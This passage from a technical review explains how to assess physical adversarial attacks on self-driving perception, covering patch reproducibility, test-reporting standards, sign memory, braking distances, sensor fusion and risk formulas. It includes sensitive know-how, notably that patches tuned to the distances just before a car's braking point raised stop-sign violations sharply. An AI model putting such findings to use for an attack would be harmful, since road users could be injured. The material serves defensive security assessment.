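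The paper's conclusions are not entirely consistent. In one passage the team reports that they could not reproduce current research results or establish a stable process for making robust physical patches, and in the next that they did reproduce the published results, after spending a lot of time on it. Most likely, they succeeded on the computer and failed with the printed patches. They blamed printing, cameras and the handling of the patches, which research papers seldom describe in detail, and concluded that the difficulty would lower any realistic assessment of this threat.

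The study offers limited guidance on how far an assessor should lower a published success rate. It covers one attack on one classifier, by a team with limited time, and its averages include combinations of signs that an attacker would avoid. The standard deviation around the starting value of 0.70 was 0.34, so some patterns worked in almost every view and others rarely did. An attacker needs only one pattern that works. The study is therefore strong evidence that published success rates don't carry over to new conditions, but weaker evidence that a patient attacker would fail.

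### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

In more recent tests, patterns have worked repeatedly outside a laboratory. Ma and colleagues filmed their posters outdoors at several angles, from 30 metres away right up to the poster, with a camera configured like those in an industrial self-driving system. The share of video frames in which the attack worked depended on the sign and the light.

| Sign that the detector reported | Sunny (about 18,000 lux) | Cloudy (about 7,000 lux) | Night (about 80 lux) |
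|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

The average over all conditions was 83.3%. These posters had an easier task than the GRAPHITE patches because they only had to look like a sign to the detector, while a patch on a stop sign has to overcome the real sign underneath. The posters worked less well on some detectors they were not designed for. At 25 to 30 metres, the fake stop sign worked in 17% of frames on one older detector and in every frame on another.

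Zimmer and colleagues had to change how real signs were read. They made ten infrared patterns for each of five goals, such as getting a stop sign read as a speed limit. With a stationary camera and about 1,000 lux of light, all the patterns worked indoors and 80% to 100% worked outdoors, depending on the goal. When they repeated the indoor test for one goal with a second camera, nine of the ten patterns worked. They then drove past the signs at 10 and 30 km/h, starting from 30 metres away, and the attack worked in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames. They did not test higher speeds for safety reasons.

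These results weaken the case for rating such attacks impractical just because experts failed to make one work in 2023. It is still unclear whether an outsider could repeat the results, since both teams tested attacks they had designed themselves. Zimmer and colleagues have published their code, which should make it easier to find out.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, give the most detail on where a printed patch works. They fixed patches to seven objects, three of them road signs, and took about 305 photographs of each object from different positions. Each patch covered about a fifth of the object. A patch's "operational envelope" is their term for the set of positions in which it succeeds.

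They also compared two ways of predicting the result. One was the usual flat simulation, which stretches a picture of the patch and pastes it into a photograph. The other was a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene from photographs, with the patch attached to the object's surface. This is how often each attack succeeded:

| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat simulation | 3D reconstruction |
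|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All positions | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The flat simulation's overall figure is only about six points too high, but at steep angles close to the object it predicted success in most photographs, when the real patch almost never worked. The reconstruction avoided that mistake and came within a percentage point overall, but partly because its errors cancelled out. Within 3 metres its figure was up to about five points too low or too high, depending on the position, and beyond 3 metres it was much too high.

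For a road sign, the error at long distance matters more. If a sign stands 2 metres to the side of a car's camera, the viewing angle is about 4 degrees at 30 metres and 27 degrees at 4 metres. It passes 45 degrees only in the last 2 metres, too late for the car to stop. Almost the whole approach is therefore at small angles and long distances, where the flat simulation underestimated the printed patch's effect and the reconstruction overestimated it. An assessor can use either method to plan a test, but still needs physical trials at the distances where the car has to react.

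Patches also weakened with distance in other tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that a detector's precision score under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved from 0 to 9 metres away. Attackers can extend the range somewhat. Yuan and Zhang found that expectation over transformations made patches work from more positions if the simulated views accounted for the scene's geometry. Making patches smoother or easier to print had little effect on where they worked.

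### What a test report must state

A test report should include at least the following details, so that readers can tell whether a result applies to the product and can repeat the test.

- Distances and angles, with a separate result for each combination. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested printed road signs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at angles up to 15 degrees, and success fell with distance even over that short range. Its signs fitted on A4 paper, so the report also has to give the size of the object.
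- Lighting, measured in lux at the surface of the object, together with its source. "Daylight" could mean anything from a dull afternoon to direct sun.
- The camera and its settings, including exposure, high-dynamic-range imaging and any infrared filter. Kühr and colleagues found that many researchers use smartphones or semi-professional cameras, and in two of their examples one sensor had ten times the area of the other. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites evidence that differences in image processing between cameras can strongly affect whether an attack works.
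- Printing, meaning the printer, the material, the size of the patch, how the tester attached it and how many copies the tester made.
- The number of independent trials for each combination of conditions.
- Every failure, including patterns that the tester discarded before the main test.

Printing introduces more variation than one might expect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patches with their printed versions and found that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. That figure counts even the slightest difference, so it doesn't show how much weaker the printed patches were. Bagley and colleagues avoid this variation by displaying patches on a screen next to life-size cardboard figures of people. This makes tests much easier to repeat and works well for comparing patches. However, it leaves out the printing and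 sticking that defeated Hamon and Junklewitz's attempt, so a patch that succeeds on a screen still needs to be tested in print.

Counting each video frame as a trial overstates the number of trials. Ma and colleagues and Zimmer and colleagues both calculated success as a share of video frames, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, and hundreds may come from a single drive past the sign, which is closer to one trial. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) used 20 separate trials for each combination of distance and angle. That is enough to tell a patch that usually works from one that rarely does, though it gives the success rate only in steps of five percentage points.

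A physical test with too few trials can't show whether the simulation was right. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) studied printed patterns for vehicles seen from the air. Its simulation gave a success rate of 0.121, but its physical test could only place the real rate below 0.133. That result is consistent with the simulated rate and also with a real rate close to zero.

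The report should also include failures without the patch. If a detector misses a patched stop sign in 60% of trials at 25 metres, and misses the same sign without a patch in 35%, the patch accounts for only 25 percentage points. Yuan and Zhang call this difference the attack gain. The security assessor needs the gain, but the safety engineers need the full 60% because that is how often the detector misses the patched sign.

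For the targeted attacker's stop sign, a tester might choose six distances between 5 and 30 metres, two lanes, and three conditions (sun, cloud and night). That makes 36 combinations, or 720 trials if each is repeated 20 times, for one pattern and one camera. A tester who can't run that many could use a reconstruction of the junction to find roughly where the attack starts to fail, then run most of the physical trials around that distance. The vandal's paint needs the same trials but no computed pattern, so it makes sense to test it first.

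## From a fooled model to a failed system

A test on single images shows how often a model errs, but a car acts on a long sequence of images and on other information. A wrong label has to get past several safeguards before it can hurt anyone.

Tracking software links the detections of an object from one frame to the next. Autoware.AI, an open-source self-driving system, starts a track after three consecutive detections and deletes it only after five consecutive misses, so a single missed frame doesn't delete a track. Some cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, and a map may show a stop sign at a certain junction. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) can't read a sign, but they can detect a lorry crossing the junction. The planning software, which chooses the car's path and speed, may then brake for the lorry with or without a sign, and a driver may read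 the sign.

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and works out the conditions under which an error passes from each step to the next. In this analysis, a missed sign leads to a traffic violation only in some situations, and only if the car has no map data for the sign.

### Four commercial cars

The best evidence on finished products is still the study of commercial cars by Wang and colleagues. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024 and tested them on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving towards signs at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. One car could read stop signs, two could read 25 mph signs and one could read both, making five functions to test. The team tried three published hiding attacks, each designed on two substitute detectors, and ran each of the 30 combinations of function, attack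 and detector three times.

An attack succeeded if the sign was missing from the car's dashboard display when the driver needed it. A stop sign has to appear before the car reaches it, but these cars display a new speed limit only when they are halfway past the sign. Without an attack, every car displayed every sign.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
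|---|---|---|
| RP2 (stickers, from Eykholt and colleagues) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but that car read the speed limit sign every time. FTE had by far the best published rate, and its original paper reported success against a commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars.

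The 6.67% averages two combinations of attack and car that worked in all three runs with 28 that failed in all three, so it isn't the chance that a given attack will work on a given car. Three runs are too few to tell whether the 28 never work or seldom do. For the owner of the vulnerable car, the relevant result is that an attack worked in all three runs.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure includes all the sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, so "at least" seems too confident.

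### Signs that a car remembers

To find out why so many attacks failed, the team parked each car, showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They drove past the spot 20, 40 or 60 seconds later. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory every time, whereas ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, while the car that the attacks fooled had memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that the need to reduce false alarms might explain why the fooled car was so vulnerable, but they couldn't inspect its software to check.

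Memory does change what an attacker has to achieve. Suppose a car has m chances to memorise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each of them with probability x. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, because a single detection puts the sign in memory:

probability of hiding = x · x · … · x = x^m

An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. It fails with probability 1 − x at each chance, and it fails overall only if it fails at all of them:

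probability of appearing = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and appearing 96.9%, although a test on single images would rate both attacks at 50%. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap when they applied their metrics to one published method's results on six other detectors. The hiding version did better than the appearing version frame by frame, but with memory included, the estimated success rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

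An altering attack makes the car read one sign as another, such as "Stop" as "Speed Limit 45". If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at the farthest point where the car can memorise the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, a false speed limit has to work at the nearest such point.

The number of chances, m, depends on speed. In the full version of the metric, m = d / (v · t), where d is the distance over which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to memorise the sign. Over 30 metres, with t at one second, m is about 13.4 at 5 mph but only 2.2 at 30 mph. An attack with x = 0.9 would hide the sign in 24% of approaches at the lower speed and 79% at the higher. The slow rooftop tests probably made the attacks less likely to succeed, so their success rate in normal traffic could be higher than 6.67%.

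### Are the chances independent?

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if success at one moment doesn't make success at the next more likely. That is doubtful for a printed pattern, because the print, the light and the model stay the same throughout the approach. If the attack in the example always either succeeded at all five chances or failed at all five, hiding and appearing would both work 50% of the time.

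*Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards against three vision-language models, which take a camera image and recommend an action in words. In 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, the models recommended the unsafe action that the attacker wanted, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. The team sampled 8 to 12 frames per approach. If frames were independent, a 75% success rate would give a longest unbroken run of about five successful frames in ten, but the longest run averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. With one model, LeapVAD, every approach had a run of more than five frames, whereas fewer than half of approaches would if frames were independent.

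Part of this clustering arises because the patches failed at the two ends of the approach, beyond 30 metres and within 5 metres. Wang and colleagues made a calculation that allows for this by using a separate rate for each distance. For RP2 in a white-box attack on YOLO v2, an older detector, the average success rate over all distances was 56.8%. When they multiplied the rates for the separate distances together and averaged over three speeds and a range of memorising times, the result was only 6.6%.

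That drop doesn't depend much on whether the attack's success at one distance is independent of its success at another. A hiding attack has to work at every distance, so it can't succeed more often than it does at its worst one. Between 5 and 10 metres, RP2 hid the sign in only 10.0% of frames, so it would succeed at most 10% of the time against a car that can memorise a sign within those 5 metres.

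Comparing the 56.8% figure with those for an untouched sign reveals another weakness in it. The untouched-sign figures come from *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same lead author.

| Distance | Patched sign missed | Untouched sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5 to 10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
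| 10 to 15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15 to 20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20 to 25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25 to 30 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 56.8% | 49.6% |

Without a patch, the detector missed the stop sign in nearly half the frames because it couldn't detect one beyond 20 metres. The patch raised the miss rate by about seven percentage points, all of it within 10 metres of the sign.

### When a detection comes too late

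A car travelling at v metres per second and braking at a metres per second squared needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. With hard braking, at 6 m/s², that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 from 30 mph and 20 from 35 mph. With gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², it is about 18, 26 and 36 metres. If the car first detects a stop sign closer than this, it will cross the line even though the sign appears on the dashboard. An assessor who wants to know whether the car stops should therefore count only detections made while the car still has enough distance to brake.

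Wang, Luo and colleagues tested in simulation whether attacks on a stop-sign detector would make a car run the sign. They filmed signs with adversarial patches from the driving lane, measured how often each detector found them in every 5-metre stretch, and passed detections at those rates to a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and speed control. They tried five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs each. The car never ran the stop sign, although the most effective attack made its detector miss the sign in 71.2% of frames.

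The reason is clearest for an attack on the YOLO v3 detector. At 30 mph, the car had to start braking about 15 metres from the line. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames, so the tracker never lost it.

The team then redesigned two of the attacks to focus on the distances between the first likely detection and the braking point. On YOLO v5, a newer detector, the share of missed frames rose from 41.0% to 62.3%. At 35 mph, violations rose from none to ten runs out of ten. Across all comparisons, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. An attacker who understands the car's braking can therefore cause many more violations with a patch that is only moderately better at preventing detection. An assessor shouldn't assume that the car will withstand such attacks because earlier ones caused no violations.

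The zero violation rates also depend on the car's settings. At 35 mph, with gentle braking and Autoware's rule of five misses, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in half the runs. With hard braking, it caused none under any of the three tracker settings. Pedestrians were less protected than signs. At 35 mph, an earlier attack that prints a pattern on a T-shirt, used without redesign, made the car hit the pedestrian in 60% of runs with YOLO v5 and in all runs with YOLO v2.

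Like the memory formula, this simulation treated frames as independent, because it dropped detections at random. At a miss rate of 60%, a detector would miss the sign in all of five independent frames 7.8% of the time. If real misses come in longer runs, the tracker will lose the sign more often than the simulation predicted.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, where each steering or braking decision changes what the camera records next.

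### Adding other sensors

Sensor fusion, which combines data from cameras, lidar and radar, should make an attack on the camera alone much harder, but researchers have seldom tested this. Only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review by Zhang and colleagues had been tested with fusion.

The benefit of extra sensors depends on how the software combines their data. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) describes early fusion, which merges the raw data before detecting anything, and late fusion, which runs a separate detector for each sensor and then compares the results. Suppose a patch hides a pedestrian from the camera in 60% of cases, and the lidar independently misses 5%. If late fusion accepts an object that either sensor reports, the car misses the pedestrian in 3% of cases. If it requires both sensors to agree, the car misses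 the pedestrian in 62%, slightly worse than with the camera alone. Requiring agreement does help against false objects, so the assessor needs to know which rule the product uses and whether the attack hides real objects or creates false ones.

An attacker can also target several sensors together. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) reports an 85.5% success rate in simulation for making a false object appear to the camera and the lidar in the same place at the same time. A real attacker would have to synchronise an infrared laser with a lidar spoofer while the car is moving. Sensor fusion offers little protection for road signs anyway, because only the camera can read them.

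### Driving models without separate steps

The safeguards described so far are found in cars with separate software for detection, tracking and planning. An end-to-end model is a single trained system that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri warn in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that this close coupling lets an error in perception reach the controls directly.

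*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked the cameras of two such models, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a simulated 1,130-metre route with dense traffic, while the other sensors worked normally. A driving score from 0 to 100 combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and violations. When an attack blurred every frame, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. When it blurred one frame in 11, about twice a second, Transfuser scored 36 and Interfuser 70. Under the scoring rules, Transfuser's 36 corresponds to two collisions with other vehicles, and Interfuser's 70 to running one red light.

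Interfuser has a separate safety controller that limits what the model can do, and Sahu and colleagues credit it with the smaller losses. The controller also made the car so cautious that it ran out of time on the route even when there was no attack. Some other results were erratic, and certain kinds of interference even raised Interfuser's score to 100. Because the experiment used a single route, it shows that brief camera faults can make cars driven by these models crash, but not how often they would.

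Detecting an object doesn't guarantee a safe response either. In the crosswalk scenario of Fernandez and colleagues, LeapVAD under attack mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of frames and recommended accelerating, the unsafe action, in 68.4%. These rates add up to 116.6%, so in at least 16.6% of frames it mentioned the pedestrian and still recommended accelerating. The study counted unsafe recommendations but didn't measure how many would have led to crashes.

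*Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch against four end-to-end planners on one recorded drive and measured predicted collisions as well as attack success. The attack success rate was 100% for all four planners. For one of them, DiffusionDrive, the predicted collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. A random pattern also had a 100% success rate on one planner but left the collision rate unchanged. Even for a system that outputs driving decisions, attack success must therefore be defined by an event on the road.

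### Tracing an error to braking, speed or collision

For each threat scenario, the assessor can follow the error through the product in five steps.

1. Find out what uses the model's output. In some cars a sign only appears on the dashboard, while in others it changes the speed.
2. Calculate the last distance at which a correct reading would help. For automatic hard braking from 30 mph this is 15 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to the dashboard travels another 20 metres first, so the limit is 35.
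3. Measure how often the attack succeeds all the way to that distance, counting whole approaches.
4. List what could still prevent the harm, such as a map, another sensor or the driver, and test whether each one works during the attack.
5. Describe the physical result, including the speed and what the car might hit.

A car that misses the targeted attacker's stop sign at 30 mph enters the junction without slowing. If lidar, the second sensor, detects a crossing vehicle 10 metres before the point of impact and the car immediately brakes at 6 m/s², the crash is less severe, but the car still hits the vehicle at about 17 mph.

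The vandal's painted sign causes harm by making the car go too fast. The dashboard shows 40 mph near a school where the limit is 25, and a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead. At 25 mph, a driver who reacts within a second and brakes hard would stop in about 22 metres. At 40 mph, the car travels 18 metres before the brakes come on and hits the child at about 34 mph.

A false object or sign can cause harm by making a car brake. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), mirrors made a nonexistent obstacle appear in a car's lidar data. The simulated car braked, and the vehicle behind ran into it. At 70 mph, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard needs a gap of at least 47 metres to avoid a collision. A false speed limit might only make the car slow gently, so the assessor has to find out how sharply the product slows down when it reads one.

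## Estimating the probability of undetected damage

Once the assessor knows what an error could do on the road, such as cause a collision at 17 mph, the next thing to estimate is how often an attack would get that far. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, start from the usual definition of risk as an expected loss:

risk = probability of damage · cost of damage

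In their model, an attack causes damage if it succeeds and nobody detects it, so the probability has two parts:

probability of damage = P(success) · P(undetected, given success)

Suppose a tester tries an attack 100 times, it succeeds 40 times, and an observer misses 10 of those successes. The probability of success is 0.4 and the probability that a successful attack goes undetected is 0.25, so the probability that an attempt succeeds undetected is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. For a car, an attack should count as successful only if the car as a whole fails, for example by missing a stop sign until it reaches the braking point.

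The result is a probability, unlike the composite scores of *FRAME* (2025), which combine feasibility, impact and success rate into one number per attack.

### Simulating the attacker

Klemenc and Trittenbach use the example of an upload filter, which blocks copyrighted pictures on a social media site. An attacker alters a picture until the filter lets it through, but a human moderator may still spot the alteration. The simulation has six steps.

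1. Collect a sample of the inputs the attacker would start from, here copyrighted pictures that the filter blocks.
2. List the attacks that this attacker has the knowledge and access to use.
3. Run every attack on every picture, and keep the altered versions that change the model's answer.
4. For each picture, discard all of these except the one with the smallest change.
5. Show that version to the moderator and record whether the moderator notices anything.
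6. Count the pictures whose altered version got past both the filter and the moderator, and divide by the size of the whole sample, including pictures on which every attack failed.

The fourth step imitates how an attacker would choose between versions of the altered picture. An attacker can't ask the moderator in advance which version looks suspicious, so the safest guess is the one that changes the picture least. A common measure of the change is the largest difference in any pixel, on the 0 to 255 brightness scale used in image files.

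The fifth step takes a lot of work because a person has to look at every picture and repeat the checks for each new model, since the attacks produce different pictures for it. Klemenc and Trittenbach replace most of this work with a curve that gives the probability that a person will miss a change of a given size. The assessor shows people a few altered pictures (30 in the paper's sketch), fits the curve to their answers, and reuses it for every model with the same task.

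Suppose the smallest successful changes to three pictures are 2, 4 and 8 brightness steps, and no attack works on a fourth. If the curve gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for these sizes, the probability of damage is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0) / 4 = 0.40.

### An experiment without observers

Klemenc and Trittenbach tried the method on four public image classifiers, including three trained to resist attacks. They used 200 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, and three attack methods, each with eight size limits.

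| Model | Estimated probability of damage | Photographs misclassified, changes up to 2 steps | Photographs misclassified, changes up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.76 | 70% | 100% |
| Engstrom-Robust | 0.44 | 16% | 48% |
| Rice-Overfit | 0.43 | 20% | 42% |
| Carmon-Semi | 0.33 | 13% | 33% |

The last two columns measure what researchers call adversarial risk, the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause within a fixed distance ε of each image:

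adversarial risk = average over x of the largest loss for any x′ within ε of x

Here the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. This measure treats every change up to the limit as invisible and ignores all larger ones, so the choice of limit can change which model looks safer. Engstrom-Robust looks safer than Rice-Overfit at a limit of 2 steps but less safe at 8. The probability of damage accounts for changes of all sizes and needs no limit. The two models' values, 0.44 and 0.43, are probably too close to tell the models apart with 200 photographs.

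Klemenc and Trittenbach had no human detection curve because nobody looked at the photographs, so they substituted one based on the models. They pooled the smallest successful changes for all four models and took the chance of missing a change of a given size to be the share of the pool that was larger.

The 0.33 for Carmon-Semi therefore doesn't mean that a third of attacks would cause damage. Each change is compared with a pool that contains it, so the average over all the models is close to a half, provided a large enough change fools each of them. Here the four figures average 0.49. Adding a very weak fifth model would lower the other four figures without making those models safer. Klemenc and Trittenbach offer this version only for comparing models, and an assessor who wants an actual probability has to involve people.

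### What people notice

Within one kind of attack, smaller changes are harder to see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Participants almost always missed changes of 1 step but caught more than 80% of changes of 8 steps. They knew what to look for, and 40 of the 50 photographs each saw were altered. A moderator or driver who expects nothing unusual would probably catch fewer.

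The size of a change predicts how visible it is much less reliably across different attacks. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, showed 127 people pictures altered by four attacks, all with the same limit of about 13 steps. People rated the pictures "not altered" or "slightly visible" 82% of the time for one attack, 63% and 27% for the next two, and 9% for the last. An attacker who showed a few friends the results of all four would choose the first, even if another had produced a smaller change. The simulation would keep the smaller change and so underestimate this attacker. Klemenc and Trittenbach accept that an attacker with access to the detector would optimise against it directly.

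Detection of a pattern on a real object also depends on the scene. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, had 126 people rate simulated pictures of vehicles from 1 to 5 for how natural they looked. The most natural-looking of five attacks averaged 2.77, against 3.93 for unaltered vehicles. Ratings changed with distance, angle and light, and attacks looked more natural from farther away. A detection rate measured beside a road sign may therefore be too high for a driver who is still 30 metres from it. The participants also had 2.5 seconds to study each picture, and a car at 30 mph travels 34 metres in that time.

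A deeper problem with using size is that noticing an alteration is different from noticing an error. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, point out that faint noise may make software report a cancer, but a radiologist looking at the same scan still sees healthy tissue and can overrule it. Similarly, a driver can read a stop sign with only a faint pattern on it. When a person checks the image as well as the software's answer, the smallest change may be the least dangerous, and a larger change that misleads both the person and the software may do more harm.

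Zhou and colleagues tested changes of this second kind. They used an image generator to add signs of cancer to healthy mammograms (breast X-rays) and remove them from others. The software had classified 363 mammograms correctly before they were altered, and it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Five radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them fake, and spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes.

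The probability of an undetected success would be about 0.691 · 0.29 = 0.20 with the best of these radiologists and 0.691 · 0.71 = 0.49 with the worst. This assumes that the fakes that fooled the software were as hard to spot as the rest, because the published detection rates cover all the fakes. The radiologists also judged only whether images were real, without making a diagnosis. In ordinary work they would be less suspicious, but would have the patient's history and earlier scans for comparison.

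Training had mixed effects. After the radiologists had studied 100 real scans side by side with their altered versions, one of them spotted 65% of fakes, up from 51%, but recognised only 49% of real scans as real, down from 65%. The least experienced radiologist spotted 27% of fakes, down from 44%. False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If one scan in 1,000 were fake, a radiologist who caught 65% of fakes and flagged 51% of real scans as fake would raise nearly 800 false alarms for each correct one, and colleagues would soon stop acting on them. An assessor should therefore ask for the false alarm rate along with any detection rate.

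Detection also has to come in time to prevent harm. A road crew that removes the stickers the next morning protects later drivers, but an attacker with a specific target may already have caused a crash.

### Cost and the list of attacks

Klemenc and Trittenbach treat the cost of damage as constant, which works for choosing between models that do the same job. The assumption can give badly wrong results when costs vary and high-cost cases are easier or harder to detect than low-cost ones.

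Suppose half of all attempts are on quiet roads, where an undetected success causes 1 unit of harm, and half are near schools, where it causes 100. The average harm is 50.5, and with a probability of damage of 0.10 the formula gives a risk of 5.05 per attempt. But if all the undetected successes are on quiet roads, because people near schools notice the altered signs, the true risk is 0.10. If they are all near schools, it is 10. The assessor should therefore multiply probability by harm separately for each situation, then add the results.

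The estimate also depends on the list of attacks. An attack missing from the list may raise the true probability of damage but can't lower it, since the attacker is free to ignore it. All three methods in the CIFAR-10 experiment use the model's internals and edit image files, so the results are weak evidence about stickers or projected light. Simple methods such as the vandal's paint belong on the list too. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on evaluations of deployed systems, concludes that they are just as hard to defend against as computed attacks.

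### How many trials are enough

A success rate from a few trials may be far from the true rate. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce n failures at least 5% of the time is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
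|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three failed runs, the number in the tests on commercial cars, are therefore compatible with an attack that succeeds more than half the time. The same calculation in reverse puts the true rate at 37% or higher after three successes in three runs.

When some trials succeed, statistical software can calculate the upper bound from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes. In the example at the start of this section, 10 of 100 attempts were undetected successes, so the estimate is 10% and the upper bound is about 16%. With 2 of 20, the estimate is the same but the bound rises to 28%.

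These bounds account only for chance in sampling. They can't correct for a missing attack or an observer who knew about the test. They also apply only to the kind of trial that the tester ran, so random changes are a poor substitute for attacks. If one random pattern in a million makes the sign reader fail, a tester who tries 10,000 has a 99% chance of finding none of these and can then report an upper bound of 0.03%. The bound is correct for random patterns, but an attacker doesn't choose patterns at random. An optimisation program uses the model's responses to move towards a pattern that works, and the attacker can change the method and try again if one attempt fails. Klemenc and Trittenbach therefore insist on simulating the attacks that a capable attacker would run.

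### Failure rates and safety standards

Meyers and colleagues, who argued that the failure rate under attack is an upper limit for accidents, did run real attacks. They define the rate as

failure rate = number of wrong labels / seconds of computing time

and compare it with the limits in safety standards. The denominator causes trouble. If a model mislabels 40 of 100 attacked images and takes 2 seconds over them, its failure rate is 20 per second. On a processor twice as fast it is 40 per second, although the model makes exactly the same mistakes. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge this effect, and also report that some defences improved the rate mainly by slowing the model down. A car's camera delivers images at a fixed pace, so an assessor should count errors per hour of driving instead.

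Meyers and colleagues also left detection out of the rate, because they read the industrial standards as requiring each component to meet the limit by itself, without credit for a separate attack detector. On that reading, a carmaker can't use an attentive driver to excuse a weak model. The assessor still needs to know how often the driver would prevent a crash.

Each model was tested on 100 attacked images, which is enough to reject a model but not to approve one. Even if all 100 attacks failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate would still be 3%. A sign reader that processes ten images a second and may fail at most once in 10¹¹ seconds needs an error rate below one in 10¹² images. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 trillion images without an error, or about 9,500 years of driving.

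Their negative conclusion doesn't depend on such precision. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they put the true failure rate between one failure per 10,000 seconds, based on unaltered images, and 100 failures per second under attack. Even the lower end of this range is far above the limit.

### From one attempt to a year

A probability of 0.10 per attempt gives no annual risk until the assessor also knows how many attempts to expect:

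expected cases per year = attempts per year · probability of damage per attempt

The estimate depends on what counts as an attempt. If the 0.10 probability applies to each approach by a vulnerable car, and 20 such cars pass a stickered sign every day for three days, one visit by the attacker leads to six expected cases.

*Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (Schwerdtner, Greßner et al., 2020) calculates risk as a model's average loss across the conditions in which it will operate, weighting each condition by its likelihood. Its example is a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance of an adversarial perturbation on a street sign. Adversarial risk is the special case in which the chance of a perturbation is 100%.

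The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to each condition. Suppose a car misses 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in fog and 40% under attack, and that 94.9% of signs are in clear weather, 5% in fog and 0.1% under attack. The car then misses about 0.185% of all signs, and attacks account for about a fifth of those misses. If attacks were ten times rarer, they would account for about 3% of misses.

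Schwerdtner and colleagues store the loss for each combination of image, perturbation and type of harm in a multidimensional table they call a risk tensor. An assessor who learns that attacks are more common than expected can reweight the losses without running the model again. The loss can also reflect the situation, so that missing a pedestrian on the road counts for more than missing one on the pavement. The method therefore doesn't have to assume that every error is equally harmful, but somebody still has to supply the weights. In their test of 20 classifiers, Schwerdtner and colleagues gave every type of perturbation equal weight and counted only whether the label changed.

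Nobody has good data on the weights for attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) finds that attacks on machine learning are less common in practice than other attacks. This finding and the scarcity of recorded incidents support a low figure for computed patterns, but they aren't enough to determine how low it should be.

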